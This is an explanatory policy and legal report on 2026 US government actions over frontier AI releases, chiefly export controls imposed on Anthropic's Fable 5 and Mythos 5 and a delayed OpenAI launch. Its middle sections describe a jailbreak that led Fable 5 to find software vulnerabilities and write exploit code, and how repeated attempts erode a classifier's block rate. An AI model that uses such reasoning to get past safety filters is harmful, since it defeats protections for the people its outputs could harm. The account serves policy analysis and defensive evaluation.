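On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry also asked them to report within 15 days on what they had done to comply. The advisory followed a row over an answer that Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

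No Indian statute required such permission. The ministry relied on the general duties of online platforms under India's information technology rules, and warned of penalties for breaking those rules. Platforms had reason to take the warning seriously, because those that neglect their duties can lose their protection from liability for what users post. Start-up founders and investors objected at once. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the advisory had not made that distinction.

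On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that still told platforms to label unreliable models but no longer asked for permission or a compliance report. The Indian request had as little legal basis as the American one and was broader, but companies could read it and ask which law required permission. OpenAI's customers had no such text to challenge in June 2026.

### Persuasion and coercion in US law

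American officials may criticise a product, warn about its dangers and ask its maker to hold it back. The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, forbids them to use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court has distinguished persuasion from such threats mainly in cases where officials pressured one business in order to silence someone else.

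In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would visit afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The commission argued that it only gave advice, but the Court considered the notices' practical effect and ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats".

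*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) brought the rule up to date. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices agreed unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if true. A plaintiff has to show conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered four factors that lower courts had used:

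- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. The ruling in the NRA's suit against Vullo came at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the NRA won only the right to continue its suit. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

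### The four factors and the GPT-5.6 request

On words and tone, the published statements on balance favor the government. Officials spoke of collaboration and denied that OpenAI needed permission, and OpenAI itself used the word "request". Altman's phrase "approving access customer by customer" and Lutnick's reported warning support the opposite view. "Please start small" is persuasion, while "do not release this without approval" is close to an order. A court would want to see the calls and messages, which could reverse the assessment.

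The government would argue that it had no authority over OpenAI, because the two White House offices behind the request advise the president and cannot regulate an AI company. *Bantam Books* weakens this argument, since the Rhode Island commission had no power to punish anyone either. OpenAI could add that the president directs the Commerce Department, which had restricted a rival's models two weeks earlier. It could also point out that CAISI, whose testers it was trying to satisfy, is part of that department. The authority factor favours OpenAI, and would do so strongly if Lutnick made the call.

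The evidence on whether OpenAI perceived a threat is mixed. The company gave up a planned launch at short notice and called this bad news. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every later model. But OpenAI presented its situation as voluntary, and in its launch statement it gave reasons other than fear: a quicker route to general release, a part in designing the framework, and doubt about what benchmarks can measure. In court, a government lawyer would cite that statement as evidence that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI would answer that a company negotiating with officials has every reason to be polite about them in public.

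OpenAI's case most needs the reported Lutnick call for the last factor, adverse consequences. No official publicly said what would happen if the company refused. Threats can be implicit, and the Fable 5 shutdown was so recent that officials hardly needed to mention it. But if a lawful action against one company turned every later request to its competitors into a threat, the government could hardly ask the industry for anything after enforcing a law. The call could provide the missing evidence of a threat, depending on what Lutnick said would happen if OpenAI went ahead.

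OpenAI would have a plausible claim of coercion if it could prove that call took place. Otherwise, the evidence shows only that the company gave in to a powerful government for a mixture of reasons, which is probably not enough. OpenAI would also have to connect the pressure to speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and that courts must ask how it burdened someone's expression. The government would reply that it was worried about a tool for breaking into computers, not about what the model might write.

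### Who could bring a case

A lawsuit over government pressure on a company can fail before a court considers the merits, as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) did. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. They had not linked particular officials' requests to particular decisions against them. The platforms had their own rules and had begun enforcing them before much of the contact with officials, so they might have removed the posts anyway. The plaintiffs also sought an order against future pressure but could not show that such pressure was likely to harm them again.

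OpenAI could more easily meet this requirement for the harm it suffered in June, because officials asked it directly and it changed its launch as a result. But it has little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model. A security firm left off the list of partners might be more willing to sue. It could cite Altman's post as evidence that the request caused the delay, which is more evidence than most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. It would still have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have served it on 26 June. The limits also ended after 13 days, long before a court could have decided the case, so the firm would need evidence that officials were likely to do the same again.

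### Signs that a request has become an order

The basic test is what would happen if the company thanked the official for the advice and launched anyway. Since outsiders rarely see anyone try, they have to rely on other signs:

- An official attaches a consequence to refusal, such as an export restriction, a lost contract or an investigation. Offering to drop an unrelated problem in return for cooperation has the same effect, as in *Vullo*.
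- Somebody who could impose that consequence makes the request or joins the conversation. A call from the Commerce Secretary carries a weight that a note from a testing unit does not.
- The company can no longer set its own launch date. A request for ten more days has an end, but a request to wait until officials are satisfied may not.
- Officials decide on individual customers, and the company leaves out those they reject.
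- Officials describe a duty without naming the law that creates it. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, whose account mentions no statute behind the word.

On the public evidence, the GPT-5.6 request partly showed the signs about customers and timing, and it showed the signs about threats only if the reported Lutnick call took place. An official who means only to ask can avoid most of these signs by putting the request in writing, giving a reason and an end date, and stating that the company may refuse without penalty. Export control staff should stay out of the conversation. If the official won't put the no-penalty assurance in writing, the company should ask which law would allow a penalty.

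## Ordering a halt through export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order depended on the disputed legal claim that someone who uses a model running on Anthropic's servers has received an export.

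### From launch to letter

Anthropic says it released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) and a law-firm article on Mondaq date Mythos 5 to April, probably confusing it with an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had held back from wide release.

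The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An anonymous person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That is one side's account, and no law gave officials the power to approve a release.

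Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), which compiles reports from several outlets. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

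The warning therefore reached the government outside the process in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed nine days earlier. The Brennan Center pointed out that the order's classified testing could not yet have started, and that the Commerce Department had only a consultative role in designing it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told members of Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When they asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported. If officials first heard of the jailbreak from Jassy, CAISI had little more than a day to assess it.

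On Friday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. On one call, according to Politico, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

The often-repeated figure of 90 minutes comes from a source familiar with Anthropic, who told Nolan that officials gave the company that long to pull its newest model and had not previously told it of any national security threat. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and the Mondaq article, both by lawyers, treat the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter. Nolan's wording could also mean that officials gave the ultimatum before sending the letter. Anthropic mentioned no deadline in its statements of 12 and 30 June and described the order as taking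 effect immediately. Nothing in the known sequence of events rules out the 90 minutes, but the figure is an anonymous claim from one side.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's letter required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to supply the models to a German engineer on a work visa in its San Francisco office, but not to a colleague with a green card.

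The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so knowing users' locations would not have been enough, and Anthropic could not check their nationality in real time. Many users also reached the models indirectly, through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction could extend to any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to Fable 5 on a foreign employee's behalf. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only by guessing who they were, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

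The Commerce Department exempted selected US organisations' use of Mythos 5 from the controls on 26 June. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned that day, while Anthropic says it returned on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 from 13 to 30 June.

### Two accounts of the dispute

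David Sacks, who was still advising the White House on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed controls. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause.

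Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak, and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Neither of its two statements mentions a request to withdraw the model or explains why Amodei turned one down, which makes Sacks's account of the request more credible. But Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the jailbreak and training a better filter, so on that Friday afternoon the choice Sacks describes, "fix it or withdraw it", could only have meant withdrawing it.

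The two sides also disagreed about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks compared it to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that, in its tests, three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. The company added that CAISI's researchers had tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

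Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more with the same technique. But the claim is about particular models and tasks, so anyone with Amazon's report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting the company's position. The government has published no technical evidence in reply, so Anthropic has the stronger public case on severity.

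Officials may have had other evidence. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the claim about the China-linked group has a single source and that much of the public record comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

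The government's stated reasons also pointed to different remedies. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, which it could do with a better filter. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Extra time would meet that concern. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, a risk that Anthropic could address by screening customers. On 12 June Anthropic could not have known which of these remedies would get the order lifted.

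Critics suspected the government of another motive, to punish Anthropic for its separate dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

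### The law behind the letter

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The letter cites a section of the Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, which lets the department impose interim controls before it writes a full rule.

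Interim controls are quick because they skip the usual public process. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that, on their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, and if not, what authority it had for skipping those steps.

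Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for exports that previously needed none. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually to stop sales to specific Chinese buyers, and often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia received such letters about its chips. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

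That breadth is hard to reconcile with the regulation Lutnick cited, section 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user will receive an item, directly or by diversion. Such users are intelligence or reconnaissance organisations in the armed forces of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section odd, because the order applied to all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to avoid by diversion, since a Russian officer could open an account through a company in Cyprus. But that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything a hostile army might want.

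A letter limited to China would also have achieved little, because Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from inside China.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. This rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American laboratory shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Boston, it has exported the design to India under this rule. Universities and chip companies have long applied for licences to cover their foreign staff.

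To resume service to any foreign person, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence. It would have filed through the department's online export portal and mentioned the letter in its application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Under its rules, the department has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. That system suits a manufacturer with a dozen foreign buyers, but a consumer service with millions of foreign users cannot apply for each of them. In practice, it needs the department to withdraw or rewrite the letter.

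Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Under the Act, each wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum per violation was set at $374,474 in January 2025, after an adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The department can also bar a company from exporting at all. If Anthropic had mistakenly let in 1,000 foreign users and the department had counted each as one violation, the maximum civil penalty at the 2025 rate would have been about $374 million. The department would be unlikely to demand that much, but Anthropic would have depended on the leniency of officials who had just shut down its main product.

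### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. A server in Virginia produces the answer and sends it back, but the model's weights stay on the server. Whether this is an export depends on what the government says it is controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

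Controls on weights fit the law best, because the weights are the technology itself. Sending them abroad would be an export, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them in California would probably be a deemed export. A control on weights would not affect the nurse, who never receives them, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that these researchers might include the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

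The letter went further and treated use of the model as a transfer of the model. The department's letter of 26 June, which relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, confirms this reading. It exempted approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These customers' employees could use Mythos 5 but had no access to its weights, so they needed an exemption only if using the model counted as receiving it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of controls to "the provision of access" unprecedented.

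The Harvard Law Review essay finds little support in the regulations for treating a foreign person's use of a model as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release", meaning that the foreign person learns something about the technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a quick look at an item need not count as a release, and that the chance to gain access to technology does not count because nothing has been revealed. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

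The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code that programmers write and read, but of the two, the rule covers only source code. Users of a hosted model get less than object code, since they don't hold a copy of the program.

Earlier guidance on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. BIS issued three advisory opinions before 2016. One of them found "no export of software" where customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The law firm credits that opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer session as a possible export. It also says the opinions depended on their facts,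 concerned providers more than users, and were not meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The department could therefore take a different position, but it would have to explain why a chatbot differs from an online spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter contains no such explanation.

The government had previously tried to control AI models by writing a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration published one that required licences to export certain model weights, and it invited comments until May, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. That May, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. This removed the obvious category under which BIS could have listed Anthropic's models.

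In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers the government may already have.

### The government's best argument

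The department could argue that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and some software and equipment for cyberattacks are controlled. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, that information has crossed the border just as if an Anthropic engineer had emailed it. Rozenshtein outlines this theory, which avoids the dispute about release because the user plainly receives the answer.

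The government would then justify the blanket ban as a precaution. Anthropic cannot predict every prompt, the jailbreak showed that its filter sometimes fails, and no one can recall an answer once it has been sent. If the company cannot separate controlled answers from harmless ones, the government could reasonably block them all until it can. The argument also fits the purpose of export law, because a foreign intelligence service wants the ability to break into networks, and an account on a hosted model might provide that without a copy of the weights.

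The argument has two weaknesses in this case. First, Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the models and did not identify any controlled answers or the items they would help someone build. Second, the case for precaution is only as strong as the evidence that the filter was failing in dangerous ways. Stopping Fable 5 kept very little from anyone if the jailbreak produced only what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would also produce.

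The Harvard essay expects the department to rely instead on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it would find it hard to dismiss the danger. The essay answers that distillation resembles reverse engineering from object code, which the rules tolerate. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the regulations expressly exempt object code but not access to a model. Even so, because distillation takes so many queries, it justifies limits on suspicious bulk users far better than a ban on a foreign student who wants help with an essay.

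Under the present rules, the government has a strong claim over foreign staff who handle the weights, an arguable one over attack code sent abroad, and a weak one over ordinary foreign use. A court could still accept the weak claim, since judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, has sued to test it. But on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had to obey the order or risk penalties before any judge could review it.

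### Where export controls miss the danger

Export controls sort people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Under the letter, a hospital in Leeds could not use Fable 5 to find flaws in its own systems, but an American criminal could in principle have kept using the jailbreak. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model when it became unavailable. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, although they had already passed whatever vetting the company did before hiring them.

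The shutdown reached American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. The law gave Lutnick no power over an American using the model at home, and he didn't claim any. If Anthropic had already checked passports, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to US citizens and permanent residents that night without fixing the jailbreak. The Mondaq article notes that during the outage the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. If other developers do the same, the next similar letter may halt only foreign use. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous for anyone to use would then need a different legal power.

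The controls can also push foreign customers elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let rivals obtain the technology, while excessive ones cut the revenue that pays for the next generation and encourage buyers to develop alternatives. He cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier examples. The reaction in Europe fitted his warning. Nolan reported that within two days a former French prime minister was describing AI as infrastructure that other countries could unplug, and politicians were calling for home-grown models.

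Using the power against one company without published criteria also affects the rest of the industry. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk as Mythos, but that any future model at its level would have to go through the government before release. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 disclaims that kind of requirement, and no regulation contains it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. That risk is real, because a company that voluntarily reports a jailbreak may be giving the government evidence for halting its model.

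Export controls are least useful against open weights. The regulations exclude technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, so published weights generally fall outside them. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might invoke this exclusion for Fable 5. That argument seems doubtful, because the public could use the model but never had a copy of it.

Timing matters more than the legal exclusion. A letter sent before publication might delay the release, although the developer could object that the government was restricting speech, as distributors of encryption software did in the 1990s. A letter sent after publication would be too late. The House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models that remained in public use had the same capability. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one, Kimi K2.7, did. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, publishes the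 weights of its Kimi models, and a letter to Anthropic would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

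## Making safeguards a condition of release

The Commerce Department had no power to order Anthropic to build a better filter for Fable 5, but it claimed the power to block foreigners' access to the model and could refuse to lift that restriction until Anthropic had built one. Regulators in the European Union can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, while American officials have to bargain for the same result. They impose a restriction, or tell a company that they might, and then say what the company could do to have it lifted or avoid it.

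The bargain can work because the government needs the company's engineers to repair the model, and the company needs the government to lift the restriction. But what a company will agree to depends on how much the restriction harms its business, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Bove (2026) wrote in Fortune that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could hinder the listing. A company in that position may agree to far more than the finding calls for.

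### The negotiation of June 2026

Officials and Anthropic talked daily after the shutdown of 12 June. Lutnick addressed his letters of 26 and 30 June to Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer. Spencer Fane read the choice of Brown over Amodei as a sign that the two sides were keeping a political quarrel out of their negotiations.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, more than 100 American institutions including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, so its researchers could work on the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. His other requirements, including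 those on Fable 5, would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because the department could rely on who its users were. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so the department had to rely on the model's filter instead.

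That filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic trained a new one to recognise the technique in the Amazon report that set off the dispute. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it does, it passes the request to the older model Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

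The figure covers one technique and is little guide to others. The protection is also weaker against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account should attract attention, but only if someone is monitoring the accounts.

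CAISI also tested the new safeguards, but only Anthropic has publicly reported its favourable verdict. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its opinion can't explain why the government kept Fable 5 offline with the old filter and allowed its release with the new one. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the controls ended once Anthropic had eased White House worries about bad actors getting around the guardrails, which suggests that fixing the one known way around the safeguards mattered more than their overall strength.

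On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and on three commitments by Anthropic, which Reuters saw in the letter and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relayed:

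- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Ghaffary and Eastland, working from a copy that Bloomberg had seen, quote the first commitment with the word "deter" instead of "detect". Compliance with "deter" would be harder to check, because a company can produce records of what it detected but can hardly prove that it deterred anything.

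Lutnick announced the outcome on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). "Approve" is a term used for permits, which Executive Order 14409 disclaims.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer than Lutnick's. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help. It would notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and send them its threat reports before publication. It would also set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

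The new classifier was the only thing Anthropic did or promised that fixed the jailbreak Amazon had found. The promise to share information clearly relates to the episode, since officials had learned of the problem from another company's chief executive, but computing power for government research has no obvious connection to it.

It is hard to tell how many of these commitments the shutdown led to. Anthropic wrote that it had been working with the agencies for ten weeks, which means the talks began in April, before it launched either model. It also described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Anthropic might have made some of them without the 18 days of export controls.

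### Which condition answers which finding

Strengthening a safeguard that has failed can burden people with harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, but gave no new rate. For a service with a million sessions a day, each extra percentage point would mean 10,000 more interrupted sessions a day. Testers can check the stronger safeguard by repeating the original jailbreak with variations, and they should also run harmless requests to measure how often it interrupts them.

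They also need to know what the filter is supposed to stop. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a hired expert breaks into a client's network to find its weaknesses. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging. The filter is meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests, and it also blocks many low-risk ones as a safety margin. Getting Fable 5 to write ransomware is therefore a serious failure of the filter in a way that getting it to find a commonplace flaw is not.

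The same post proposes a scale for jailbreaks, from 0 for informational to 4 for critical. The score combines how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. With such a scale, an official could require a company to fix any jailbreak at level 3 within, say, 48 hours.

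A jailbreak's score depends heavily on the comparison with existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored at or near zero, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but Anthropic drafted the scale with its partners, including Amazon, and it would have made the government's case in June look very weak. If officials adopt the scale, someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

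Vetting users makes more sense for a dangerous capability that no filter can confine to good uses. A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request and differ only in identity and authorisation. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to known good actors, so vetting could eventually permit a looser filter. The developer loses some customers by vetting, and customers have to complete paperwork. An inspector can compare the approved list with the company's account records, but may not be able to tell from them whether an approved customer has lent its account to a contractor.

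Staged access, the other remedy for a dangerous capability, delays the developer's revenue and makes defenders outside the first group wait. Dates and customer numbers are easy to check, but they don't show whether the first group used the time to repair flaws. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 had no published test for this. A better condition would open the second stage once the first group had repaired an agreed share of the flaws it found.

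Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter lets through. It can also catch a model acting outside its instructions, provided the company monitors its own staff's use as well as its customers'. But monitoring reduces privacy, because reviewers may have to read confidential code, which a bank or a hospital may be unable to allow. Government testers could check the monitoring by opening ordinary accounts, trying a known jailbreak and timing the company's response. Anthropic's June promise of round-the-clock monitoring covered only the channels through which people submit jailbreaks, not the accounts of people who might be using them.

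Reporting lets officials know when another condition has failed, though it doesn't fix the failure. The main drawback for the company is that officials may use each report to justify the next restriction. Compliance is also hard to check, because officials may not know about incidents the company doesn't report. They can, however, compare the company's reports with what outsiders find. For example, Anthropic invites researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and an inspector could ask why a serious submission there was never reported to the government.

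None of these conditions does much about stolen weights, and in Anthropic's published commitments only the planned industry standard comes near the subject.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 has developers and the government choose trusted partners together but sets no criteria for the choice. No published criteria accompanied the Commerce Department's annex of 26 June either. Anthropic described the organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", but outsiders could not tell which companies would qualify, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). One known ground for exclusion was close links to China. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with such links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

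The annex also went further than the law behind it, since an American water company with an all-American staff needed no exemption to use Mythos 5. Anthropic nevertheless restored access to the organisations the government had approved. On the day the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials about adding more partners at home and abroad, although no licence requirement remained.

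Suppose two security firms are competing for a hospital's business. Only the one on the list can search the hospital's software with Mythos 5, so the government has helped decide who wins the contract. Neither firm knows the criteria for getting on the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Semafor described European officials and other American allies as frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington.

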